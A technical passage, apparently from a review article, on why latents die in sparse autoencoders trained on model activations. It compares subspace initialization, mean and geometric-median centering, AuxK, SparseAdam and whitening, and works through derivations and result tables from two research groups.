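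The drawback of the firing-rate rule is instead a dense start. With a million latents, a 1% rate means 10,000 are active per input. That is 50 times fewer than zero biases would give on centred data, but far more than the tens or hundreds that a trained autoencoder normally uses. The dense start does give every latent plenty of gradient. If the rate holds, each one fires about 100,000 times in the first 10 million tokens, so none would count as dead by the usual definition.

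Thousands of latents can together reconstruct an input without any of them representing a feature, and they may drift away from useful starting directions in the process. Anthropic's sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises linearly over the whole run, so it does little to prevent this at first. A lower starting firing rate would shorten the dense phase but give each latent fewer inputs to learn from. Anthropic does not say how it chose 10,000 or whether it tried other values.

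## Starting weights inside the subspace that activations occupy

Wang and colleagues' Active Subspace Initialization draws random starting weights within the subspace spanned by the directions along which the activations vary most. (A subspace is a flat slice through the origin of a larger space, like a plane in three dimensions.) The method uses the data only to find those directions, whereas Anthropic's blend builds each latent's starting weights from one sampled activation vector. It is meant for activations that vary very little along many directions in their space.

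### Effective rank

Wang and colleagues measure how many directions a set of activations uses by its effective rank. The calculation starts with a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them by how far the data extends along each. The singular value s_j gives the extent along direction j. Dividing each singular value by their sum turns them into shares p_j, and

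effective rank = exp(−Σ_j p_j ln p_j)

Four equal singular values each have a share of 0.25, and the effective rank is 4. If only one singular value is nonzero, the effective rank is 1. Singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 1.09 and an effective rank of 2.97.

Effective rank gives weak directions more weight than their share of the variance. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so in the last example the first direction holds 36/42, or 86%, of the variance, yet the effective rank is almost 3. Activations whose effective rank is 60% of their number of dimensions may therefore have most of their variance in far fewer directions.

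In the paper, the effective rank is about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has 4,096 dimensions and an effective rank of about 2,500. The estimate hardly changed between five separate samples of 10 million tokens.

An attention layer's output is the sum of the outputs of its heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, and each writes into a 128-dimensional subspace. If those subspaces were perpendicular, together they would fill all 4,096 dimensions. Wang and colleagues attribute the output's low effective rank to overlap between the subspaces.

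The gap between attention and the rest is less regular than the headline suggests. These are the effective ranks at the middle layers of four models, with the percentage of the full dimension in brackets:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
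| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. Someone training on code or on Qwen3-4B should measure the residual stream's effective rank rather than assume it is close to full.

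### The link with dead latents

Wang and colleagues first looked for a connection between effective rank and dead latents in Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Among dictionaries with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, low effective rank was associated with a high share of dead latents.

They then trained their own autoencoders at three layers. The table gives the share of dead latents for 32,768 latents.

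| Activations | Effective rank | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 15 attention | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 23 attention | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 7 residual | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Layer 15 residual | 3,611 | 46% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23 residual | 3,634 | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Attention outputs have far more dead latents than the residual stream in the same layer, even with half or twice as many latents. But within each kind of activation, effective rank predicts little about how many latents die. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 differ in effective rank by less than 1%, but at k = 32, 46% of the latents were dead in one autoencoder and 0.26% in the other. At k = 128, layer 23's attention output has both a higher effective rank and more dead latents than layer 15's. Something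 besides effective rank must therefore affect the number of dead latents a good deal.

The rates in this table also don't match the paper's main runs, which left 37% of latents dead on layer 15's attention output at k = 60. The table shows 55% at k = 64, where I would expect slightly fewer. The paper describes the same training settings for both, so I would trust comparisons within each set of runs more than the absolute numbers.

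### How Active Subspace Initialization works

The method changes only the starting weights:

1. Take a batch of activation vectors and subtract their mean.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the result.
3. Keep the m directions with the largest singular values, as the columns of a matrix V.
4. Draw the decoder columns at random as usual, then replace each column v_i by its projection VVᵀv_i, the part of it that lies within those m directions.
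5. Set the encoder to the decoder's transpose.

If m equals the full dimension, step 4 changes nothing and the result is the ordinary transpose initialization. Training does not constrain the weights to stay in the subspace.

Suppose three-dimensional activations, after subtracting the bias, vary along the first two axes and are always zero on the third. A random latent has (0.6, 0, 0.8) as both its encoder row and its decoder column. On the input (2, 1, 0), it fires at 1.2 and writes (0.72, 0, 0.96), which lowers the squared error from 5 to 3.56. The 0.96 on the third axis only adds error. Projecting the latent onto the first two axes and rescaling it to length 1 gives (1, 0, 0). It now fires at 2 and writes (2, 0, 0), which lowers the squared error from 5 to 1.

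The one-latent calculation for the transpose start extends this to higher dimensions. In that calculation, a matched latent with a random direction changed the squared error by −1 on average, for inputs of squared length d. If the inputs evenly fill only an m-dimensional subspace, a random latent still changes the error by −1 on average, while a latent of length 1 inside the subspace changes it by an average of −d/m. With d = 4,096 and m = 768, that is −5.3.

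In this idealized case, the improvement comes from the decoder. Removing the part of an encoder row outside the subspace doesn't change the pre-activations, because that part has a dot product of zero with every input. But the part of a decoder column outside the subspace adds error whenever the latent fires. Real activations extend weakly into the remaining directions, so the true advantage must be smaller than 5.3.

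### Results on attention outputs

The main experiment used the attention output of layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents, k = 50, m = 768 and 800 million training tokens. The baseline and AuxK runs are those described in the section on the transpose start, and the figures are again averages over three seeds.

| Method | Dead latents | Normalized error | Rise in language-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
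| Baseline | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.00838 |
| AuxK | 55 | 0.322 | 0.00796 |
| Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 | 0.00785 |

Subspace initialization therefore does slightly better than AuxK on every measure, without an auxiliary loss. The only extra computation it needs is one singular value decomposition before training. The methods ranked in the same order on both dead latents and reconstruction error at k = 40, 60 and 70. The advantage in language-model loss was less certain, and at k = 70 it was smaller than the variation between seeds.

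Wang and colleagues repeated the k = 50 comparison with 15 seeds per method. The new start did better on all three measures, with a largest p-value of about one in a million in a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. So the difference from AuxK is real in this setting but small, with reconstruction error 1.7% lower.

Projecting the starting weights onto a random subspace instead, which served as a control, increased the number of dead latents, the reconstruction error and the language-model loss at every subspace size. This suggests that starting the latents in fewer dimensions helps only if the activations use those dimensions.

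The size of the subspace matters much less, and anything from 256 to 2,048 dimensions worked acceptably. Wang and colleagues suspect that a very small subspace misses information needed for reconstruction and crowds the latents together. The documentation for the group's training library, OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, suggests starting at about half the model's dimension and adjusting for the effective rank. For this Llama model, half is 2,048, the top of the acceptable range, whereas Wang and colleagues used 19% of the model's dimension.

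768 dimensions is less than a third of this layer's effective rank, so the method starts latents only in the strongest directions and relies on training to reach the others. Wang and colleagues tested whether this makes latents miss features in weak directions by measuring the reconstruction error within the nearly unused part of the space. The error was 0.00350 for the baseline and 0.00334 with the new start. Neither method produced a live latent with a cosine similarity above 0.15 to that part of the space. Either the signal there is too faint for an autoencoder to learn, or there are no separate features there. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the new start evidently doesn't make the problem worse.

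The extra live latents also seem to be about as good as the baseline's. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each autoencoder, 31 from the one with the new initialization and 30 from the baseline showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. The sample is too small to detect a moderate difference.

### Other layers and another model

Wang and colleagues got more mixed results when they trained autoencoders on the attention outputs of two more Llama layers and two layers of Qwen3-8B. They also used a different text dataset for Qwen3-8B.

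| Layer | Dead: baseline | Dead: AuxK | Dead: new start | Error: AuxK | Error: new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 | 0.2024 | 0.2014 |
| Qwen, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Qwen, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 | 0.2813 | 0.2809 |

AuxK left fewer dead latents than the new initialization in three of the four cases, and far fewer at Llama's layer 7. But the new initialization had lower reconstruction error in all four. Its largest advantage, about 3%, was at Llama's layer 7, where it also had the most dead latents. At Qwen's layer 26, the errors differed by only 0.1%.

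The number of dead latents is therefore a poor way to choose between these two methods, because AuxK can keep a latent firing without making it very useful.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a 768-dimensional subspace didn't suit layer 7 because of the layer's lower effective rank. This is plausible but untested. Layer 7's effective rank is only 6% below that of layer 15, where the same subspace size left 4 dead latents. Running layer 7 with a smaller subspace would be an easy check.

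The method helped very little on the residual stream after layer 15. Wang and colleagues expected this, because the activations there are close to full rank and fewer latents die to begin with. But their grid shows 46% of latents dead on that residual stream at k = 32 and 8% at k = 64, so the method probably still had quite a few latents to save at k = 50. If so, those latents died for a reason that a better choice of subspace doesn't fix.

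The method did work for Lorsa, a sparse replacement for an attention layer, made up of many small heads. Lorsa heads read from one space and write to another, which is the same difficulty that transcoders have. Wang and colleagues divide the new heads into groups, one for each head of the original layer. They start each new head's reading direction inside the subspace its original head uses, then pass that direction through the original head's weights to get the new head's writing direction. Under identical training settings, this initialization sharply reduced the number of dead heads and improved reconstruction.

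This seems to me a better solution to the transcoder problem than copying a transpose, because the model's own weights determine which output corresponds to which input. The step would need some adaptation because an MLP layer is nonlinear. Wang and colleagues suggest trying the idea on transcoders but have not done so.

### A million latents and SparseAdam

The paper's abstract reports that dead latents fell from 87% to below 1% in autoencoders with a million latents. Wang and colleagues got the share below 1% only when they combined the new starting weights with SparseAdam in place of Adam. That combination also had the lowest reconstruction error at large scale. With the new starting weights alone, error was lower than with the baseline or AuxK in all runs from 16,000 to a million latents, but at the largest sizes many latents were dead, more than with AuxK.

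SparseAdam updates a latent's weights and running averages only on steps where the latent has a nonzero gradient, whereas ordinary Adam updates them on every step. Wang and colleagues attribute dead latents to "stale momentum", where a latent that fires after a long inactive period gets a disproportionately large update that can permanently stop it from firing.

The size of that update follows from Adam's two running averages. With the paper's settings, the average of the gradients keeps 90% of its value at each step, and the average of the squared gradients keeps 99.9%. After many thousands of steps without a gradient, both are almost zero. A single new gradient g then raises the gradient average to 0.1g and the squared-gradient average to 0.001g². Adam divides the gradient average by the square root of the squared-gradient average, so the weight moves by about 3 times the learning rate.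 The gradient average takes a few dozen steps to decay, and it keeps moving the weight in the same direction during that time, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate. Under SparseAdam, the weights of a latent that gets regular gradients move by roughly one learning rate each time it fires and don't change in between.

Starting weights inside the activation subspace matters more in wide autoencoders because their latents fire less often. With k = 50 and batches of 4,096 inputs, the average latent fires about six times per batch in an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, but only about once every five batches in one with a million. Rare latents go far longer without firing.

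### Why a dense phase undoes the benefit

All of these results come from autoencoders that are sparse from the first step. Wang and colleagues also tried the method with JumpReLU under two training schedules, and it worked with only one.

Starting the weights inside the activation subspace made little difference under Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which sets the initial biases by firing rate and begins training with dense activations. It helped when the encoder biases started at zero and the sparsity coefficient stayed fixed, which brought L0 down early in training. With TopK, the benefit likewise disappeared if k began high and fell during training.

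Wang and colleagues attribute this to latents drifting out of the active subspace while L0 is high, on the order of half the model's dimension, or about 2,000 here. They don't explain the drift, but the decoder gradient could cause it. When a latent fires, its decoder column moves towards the remaining error. Two thousand active latents in a 768-dimensional subspace can reconstruct almost everything inside it, so most of the remaining error lies outside, and the columns move that way. The error may be small, but Adam rescales the gradients, so the columns can still move at nearly full speed. With only 50 active latents, plenty of error remains inside the subspace and the columns mostly stay there.

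For a dense start, Wang and colleagues recommend first projecting the activations onto their strongest directions and training the autoencoder on the result until L0 reaches its target range. The latents can't drift out of this subspace because the autoencoder's inputs contain no other directions. The projection can then be folded into the weights, and training continues in the full space.

### What remains unexplained

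Wang and colleagues show a strong correlation between low rank and dead latents but don't settle its cause, which they say may be the dynamics of optimization or competition between latents. Their experiments show that the starting directions matter, since the baseline and the new start differ only in those directions. The experiments don't show how a latent that starts partly outside the subspace dies. Simon and colleagues favour the competition explanation, in which only latents aligned with the few strongest directions reach the top k. They found whitening, which equalizes the variance of all directions, more dependable in extreme cases.

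A smaller shift from the activation mean may also contribute, but the experiments don't isolate this effect. Wang and colleagues start both biases at zero, so the activation mean μ shifts latent i's pre-activation by w_i·μ. They subtract the mean when finding the strongest directions, but leave it in the autoencoder's input. If part of μ lies outside the chosen subspace, the projected encoder rows no longer respond to that part, and the shift shrinks. The projection would drop a dimension with a large, nearly constant value, because the activations barely vary along it.

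The random-subspace control doesn't rule out that some of the improvement comes from removing the mean of the activations. A random projection removes about the same share of the mean as of the variation, so it leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. Repeating the main experiment on mean-centred activations would show how much of the improvement comes from the subspace and how much from removing the mean.

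## How an activation mean far from zero leaves latents dead before training

In a 2026 ICML paper, Simon and colleagues measured the effect of the activation mean by itself in 19 models, though not on Llama's attention outputs. They had trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on several models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They report that 50% to 95% of latents end up unused in many biology and vision models, and they trace most of these deaths to the state of the autoencoder before training.

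They count a latent as dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples, or on 256,000 examples during training, far fewer than the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues use.

### Shift and signal

With all biases at zero, the pre-activation of latent i splits into two parts:

w_i·x = w_i·μ + w_i·(x − μ)

The shift, w_i·μ, is the same for every input. The signal, w_i·(x − μ), depends on what the input contains.

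Suppose one activation dimension is always close to 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If an encoder row of length 1 has an entry of 0.01 for the large dimension, that dimension shifts the latent's pre-activation by about +10. An entry of −0.01 shifts it by about −10. The other dimensions together add variation with a standard deviation of about 1, so the first latent fires on every input and the second never fires.

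Real models have such dimensions. OSU NLP Group's *bird mae debugging* describes one in BirdMAE, a model of bird sounds, where a single dimension out of 1,024 never fell below about 2,550 in 300,000 activation vectors. Simon and colleagues found a handful of large, nearly constant dimensions in AlphaFold3 and in the protein language model ESM3, and none in GPT-2. They summarize the problem by the mean-to-spread ratio

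γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. GPT-2 has a γ below 1 and AlphaFold3 has one of about 15.

### Deriving the death rates

The derivation treats each encoder row as a random unit vector. Its dot product with a fixed vector is roughly Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. Across latents, the shift therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The average squared distance of an input from the mean is ‖σ‖², so the signal has a typical standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.

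A latent whose shift is −t fires only if its signal exceeds t. Over N independent inputs, the expected number of times this happens is

N(1 − Φ(t√d/‖σ‖))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Simon and colleagues treat the latent as dead if this expected number is below 1. That is the case when t is more than C standard deviations of the signal, with

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

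For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. Under ReLU, the dead latents are those with a shift below −C‖σ‖/√d, and their share is

P(dead under ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels, so the same formula applies to models with 384 dimensions and models with 4,096. The formula depends on μ only through its length, regardless of how many dimensions contribute to that length.

TopK is harder on latents, because a positive pre-activation also has to be among the k largest. When γ is high, the shifts differ from latent to latent by much more than the signal can move them, and nearly the same k latents win on every input. The pre-activation needed to win is then roughly constant. It is the value that only a fraction k/n of the shifts exceed:

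t_k‖μ‖/√d, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

A latent dies if a signal of C standard deviations would still leave it below this value. Dividing by ‖μ‖/√d as before gives

P(dead under TopK) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This share includes the latents whose pre-activations are always negative. (Simon and colleagues call it "dead-by-TopK", but in some of their results the same term covers only the latents that have positive pre-activations and lose the competition.)

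For AlphaFold3, with γ = 15, k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42 and C/γ is 0.284. The ReLU formula gives a dead fraction of Φ(−0.284), or 39%. The TopK formula gives Φ(2.13), or 98%, which leaves about 130 of the 8,192 latents live. The measured dead fraction at initialization was 99%.

| γ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK (k = 64, n = 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
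| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99.0% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The dead-latent rate for ReLU levels off at 50% because a random encoder row is as likely to point along the mean as against it. On synthetic data, the TopK formula is accurate only for γ above about 3. At lower γ, the signal changes the ranking of the latents, so the pre-activation required to be in the top k varies from input to input.

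The share of latents counted as dead depends little on the number of inputs tested. At γ = 15, the ReLU rate is 40% with 10,000 inputs, 39% with 100,000, and 38% with a million.

### Heavy tails

The derivation assumes that the inputs are independent and the signal is Gaussian. If the signal has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so that very large values are more common, a rare input can activate a latent that is dead according to the formula.

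In ESM3, for example, the largest signal in 100,000 inputs had a median of 8.0 standard deviations across 5,000 random encoder directions at layer 29, nearly twice the 4.3 expected from a Gaussian. Replacing C with 8 at γ = 10 lowers the calculated ReLU death rate from 34% to 21%.

Simon and colleagues check for this problem in a single pass over the activations by computing the excess kurtosis of each dimension, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian. In ESM3 and another protein model, the ReLU formula was accurate to within 1% for layers with a kurtosis near zero, but overstated the rate of dead latents by 5% to 9% for layers above 0.5. Heavy tails only reduce the number of dead latents, so Simon and colleagues recommend treating the formula as an upper bound.

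### The test on 454 layers

On synthetic data, Simon and colleagues varied the mean and the spread one at a time, holding the other fixed. Death rates followed the same curve in γ in both cases, across dictionaries from 10 to 100 times the input dimension and k from 5 to 100. This shows that the ratio γ causes the deaths in their setup.

They then initialized autoencoders on 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 under ReLU and 0.89 under TopK. This measures whether layers with a higher γ tend to have more dead latents, but not whether the predicted percentages are right. Layers of the same model resemble each other, so the 454 layers amount to far fewer than 454 independent tests, although the relation held both within and between model families.

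The correlations depend on the team's choice to normalize each token's activation vector before computing γ, which removes differences in length between tokens. With zero biases, doubling an input doubles every pre-activation and changes neither their signs nor their order, but a few very long inputs inflate ‖σ‖ and make γ misleadingly small. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, normalization raised γ by a median factor of 5.3. Without normalization, that model's layers with higher γ tended to have fewer dead latents (rank correlation −0.61). Anyone computing γ for a new model should normalize the tokens first, even if the autoencoder will train on the original activations.

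Language models gave the least trouble. The team could reach zero dead latents without centering on every language model for which it trained autoencoders. At initialization, though, 33% of latents were dead at layer 11 of GPT-2 and 68% at layer 5 of ModernBERT, a recent bidirectional model. Training can evidently repair a moderate offset. But the largest language models in the suite have only about 400 million parameters, so this is weak evidence that training would do the same for an 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama-3.1-8B.

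### Which dead latents revive

A dead latent gets no gradient, so only changes elsewhere in the autoencoder can revive it. Simon and colleagues found which changes matter by training on synthetic data with one part of the autoencoder frozen at a time. Each input had 50 dimensions and contained five active features out of 100 true features, plus a constant offset in one dimension. The autoencoder had 100 latents, k = 5 and a shared bias b that started at zero.

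At γ = 20, most latents that had positive pre-activations but never reached the top k revived within 200,000 steps, because the activations of the live latents shrank. Freezing the shared bias did not change how fast they revived.

Latents with negative pre-activations on every input revived far more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. With the shared bias frozen, none revived, and their pre-activations did not change during training.

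Separate biases don't help such latents recover either, so anyone using separate biases on activations with a high γ has more reason to subtract the mean first.

### Why the bias learns the mean slowly

With γ up to 5, the shared bias moved about 99% of the way to the mean in 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had moved about 90% of the way with γ = 20, but only 50% to 70% with γ of 30 or more. In the runs with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead at the end.

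One cause is that encoder weights multiply the input and the bias does not. When an input entry is 1,000, a small change to its weight has 1,000 times the effect of the same change to the bias. Simon and colleagues found that the ratio of the gradient on the encoder weights for the outlier dimension to the gradient on the encoder bias grows linearly with ‖μ‖. The chain rule guarantees this, since the two gradients differ by a factor of the input entry. A more informative run used SignSGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. Latents still learned to reconstruct the mean within a few thousand steps at every ‖μ‖ tested, while the bias got about 60% of the way in a million steps at ‖μ‖ = 10 and barely moved at ‖μ‖ = 200.

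The bias also approaches the mean more slowly once the live latents reconstruct the offset. At γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps with all weights frozen, but only 87% after a million steps when the weights trained alongside it.

The length of the mean therefore matters separately from γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead. AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000 and ESM3's about 500. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. (The 72% for AlphaFold3 in the comparison with GPT-2 comes from other runs, apparently with an auxiliary loss.)

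In the AlphaFold3 case, Adam's steps are far too small for the bias to reach the activation mean during training. Even if the mean were spread evenly over all 384 dimensions, each bias entry would have to move by about 4,100. The highest learning rate in the sweep was 0.001, so 100,000 steps can move an entry by roughly 100, or 2.4% of the way. The measured progress was below 0.3%.

Dividing all activations by one constant would shorten the distance without changing γ. This should speed up revival but leave just as many latents dead at the start. The closest test in the paper normalizes each token to length √d. On ESM3's layer 24, this reduced dead latents to about 20%, but the autoencoder captured fewer biological concepts than the plain baseline.

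### Why AuxK helps only at moderate γ

AuxK gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, and it did not make the bias learn faster at any γ from 8 to 50. It still reduced the number of always-negative latents at γ = 20 by preventing new ones from forming.

New dead latents form while others revive. At first, the latents best aligned with the mean fire strongly on every input and learn to reconstruct it. Their decoder columns have length 1, so reconstructing the mean takes very large activations. When those activations later shrink, the pre-activation needed to reach the top k drops too. Some latents that had never fired then reach the top k, but the same downward pressure pushes other latents' pre-activations below zero on every input. AuxK trains latents that have fallen out of the top k while their pre-activations are still positive, which keeps many of them from falling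 below zero.

How much this helps depends on how many latents die that way. At γ = 14, always-negative latents rose by 15 percentage points while outranked ones fell by 52. At γ = 30, always-negative latents rose by 31 points and outranked ones fell by 32, so the total barely changed. AuxK kept new deaths near zero up to γ = 20 but could not prevent them at γ = 30, where most always-negative latents had also been dead since initialization and AuxK could not act on them. Training on real activations showed the same pattern. On one layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, outranked latents fell by 79 points while always-negative ones rose by 76.

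The limit on AuxK is less strict than the paper's summary suggests. In one synthetic experiment at γ = 40, AuxK left almost no latents dead after about 800,000 steps. In another at the same γ, with 8,192 latents, over 84% stayed dead at all but the highest learning rate. AuxK may sometimes work at high γ if the learning rate is high enough and there is enough compute.

### Starting the bias at the centre

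Starting the shared bias at the mean μ removes the shift without adding computation during training. If the biases are separate, the simplest approach is to subtract the mean from the data, as two recent papers do. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) uses mean-centred activations from a protein-folding model. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the training mean from image activations so that the latents learn variation around the average rather than a shared offset.

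On synthetic data with γ = 40, Simon and colleagues found that centering left almost no dead latents at any point in training and reduced the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten. The average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without, so the uncentered baseline had largely failed to find the features.

The test on a real model used layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8. By the end of training, about 75% of latents were dead in the baseline and about 25% with AuxK. With centering alone, the share of dead latents stayed near zero throughout.

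They then tested whether the extra latents were useful, using 187 biological concepts from SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a concept as captured by a dictionary if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.7.

| Latents | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
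| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts, while an uncentred one four times as large captured 73. The number of live latents probably explains much of this difference. In a related run with k = 64, only about 1,400 of the 8,192 uncentred latents were alive, which is fewer than the total number of latents in the smallest centred dictionary. The concept counts come from runs with k = 16, so the comparison is only approximate. Those runs also did not use AuxK, which many people would use instead of centring and which had already dealt with most of the dead latents on this layer.

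Centering also raised a separate score, which uses another model to measure how similar the inputs that most strongly activate a latent are. On ESM3, twice as many latents scored above 0.5 with centering as without it. On DINOv3, almost all latents scored close to zero without centering, and most scored above zero with it.

The benefit of centering grew with γ across the suite. GPT-2 and Pythia hardly changed, as expected, because they already trained without dead latents. These results are decent evidence that centering does little to keep latents alive in small language models, and strong evidence that it matters in some protein and vision models.

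### The geometric median against the mean

Simon and colleagues start the bias at the geometric median, estimated from 500 tokens. On 15 of their 19 models, the median is so close to the mean that choosing between them makes no difference, but on the other four the choice matters a great deal. The table gives the share of latents dead at initialization in each model, for the layer where the effects of the two centres differed most.

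| Model and layer | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing. A few tokens with extremely long activation vectors pull the mean away from almost all the data.

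Suppose 99% of tokens scatter around the origin with a spread of 1, and the remaining 1% lie 500 away in one direction. The mean is 5 away from the ordinary tokens' centre, while the geometric median stays almost exactly at that centre. Subtracting the mean therefore gives the ordinary tokens a constant offset of five times their spread. This corresponds to γ = 5, where the TopK formula gives a death rate of 94%. The earlier bound, that the mean and the geometric median differ by at most ‖σ‖, allows a gap this large because the rare tokens also inflate ‖σ‖.

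These figures are the clearest published reason to prefer the geometric median, which Anthropic chose in 2023 without giving a reason. Two other robust centres, the median of each coordinate and a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, gave essentially the same results. Simon and colleagues say they chose the geometric median because it needs no trimming fraction and is affine-equivariant. The second reason is not quite right, since the geometric median follows shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling of the data but not arbitrary stretching.

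### ReLU and JumpReLU

Most of these experiments use TopK. ReLU and JumpReLU runs are harder to compare, because they can end with very different L0.

With JumpReLU, centering lowered dead latents from 62.8% to zero on DINOv2-L, another vision model, and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Centering also left no dead latents on AlphaFold3 and on Evo1, a model trained on DNA, but L0 ended above 640 against a target of 64. These two results should not count as successes, because a latent is much less likely to die when ten times as many can fire.

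ReLU autoencoders can lose latents during training even if none are dead at the start. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a centred ReLU autoencoder began with no dead latents and ended with about 80% dead under the strongest L1 penalty. Learning rates that are too high also kill latents. Ghost gradients, an older Anthropic method that sends an artificial gradient to dead latents, helped somewhat with deaths caused by the penalty but did not fix those caused by an activation mean far from zero. The suspected reason is that the artificial gradient depends exponentially on the pre-activation, so it is tiny when the pre-activation is far below zero.

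### When the variance lies in very few directions

Centering still left most latents dead on Evo1, with 73% dead at initialization (down from 96%) and about 58% dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, account for 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations.

The signal's variance for latent i is w_iᵀΣw_i, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the variance is spread evenly across directions, it is similar for every random latent. If nearly all of it lies along one direction u, every pre-activation is close to (w_i·u)(u·x). The same k latents then have the largest pre-activations whenever u·x is positive, and another k do whenever it is negative. With k = 64, that leaves at most 128 live latents out of 8,192. Evo1 is less extreme because it has several strong directions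 and some variance elsewhere, but the median pre-activation variance of its live latents was still 2.9 times that of its dead ones.

Simon and colleagues looked for the same problem in every layer of every model. These are the worst layers of eight models after centering, with the share of latents dead at initialization:

| Model and layer | Effective rank, share of d | No centering | Centred | Whitened |
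|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22% | 98.1% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |

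The paper advises whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension. This rule is cautious, since eight of the paper's 19 models had a worst layer below 2%, and in three of those eight, centering alone left under 3% of latents dead.

The percentages also can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues'. Wang's group computes effective rank from the singular values, while Simon's uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring gives the strongest directions a larger share of the total, which lowers the effective rank. For example, the singular values 6, 2, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 2.97 by Wang's method and 1.71 by Simon's. A layer at 60% by Wang's method could therefore be much lower by Simon's. The 2% rule applies only to effective rank computed from the eigenvalues, on normalized tokens.

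### Whitening and its costs

PCA whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the activations so that the principal components become the axes, and rescales them to a variance of 1 along each axis. All random latents then have the same signal variance, so none starts with an advantage. Whitening left no dead latents at initialization on any of the 19 models.

Partial whitening can be enough to eliminate dead latents. It replaces each eigenvalue λ_j with λ_j^(1−α), where α = 0 is centering alone and α = 1 is full whitening. On Evo1, the share of dead latents reached zero at an α of about 0.6, which turns a variance ratio of 1,000 to 1 into about 16 to 1. Rescaling the original dimensions to equal variance, without the rotation, only lowered the share from 73% to 49%, because it leaves the dimensions correlated.

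The drawback of whitening is that it changes the training objective if the autoencoder computes its error on the whitened activations. A direction that had a thousandth of another's variance then counts equally in the error. Some low-variance directions may carry useful information and others only noise.

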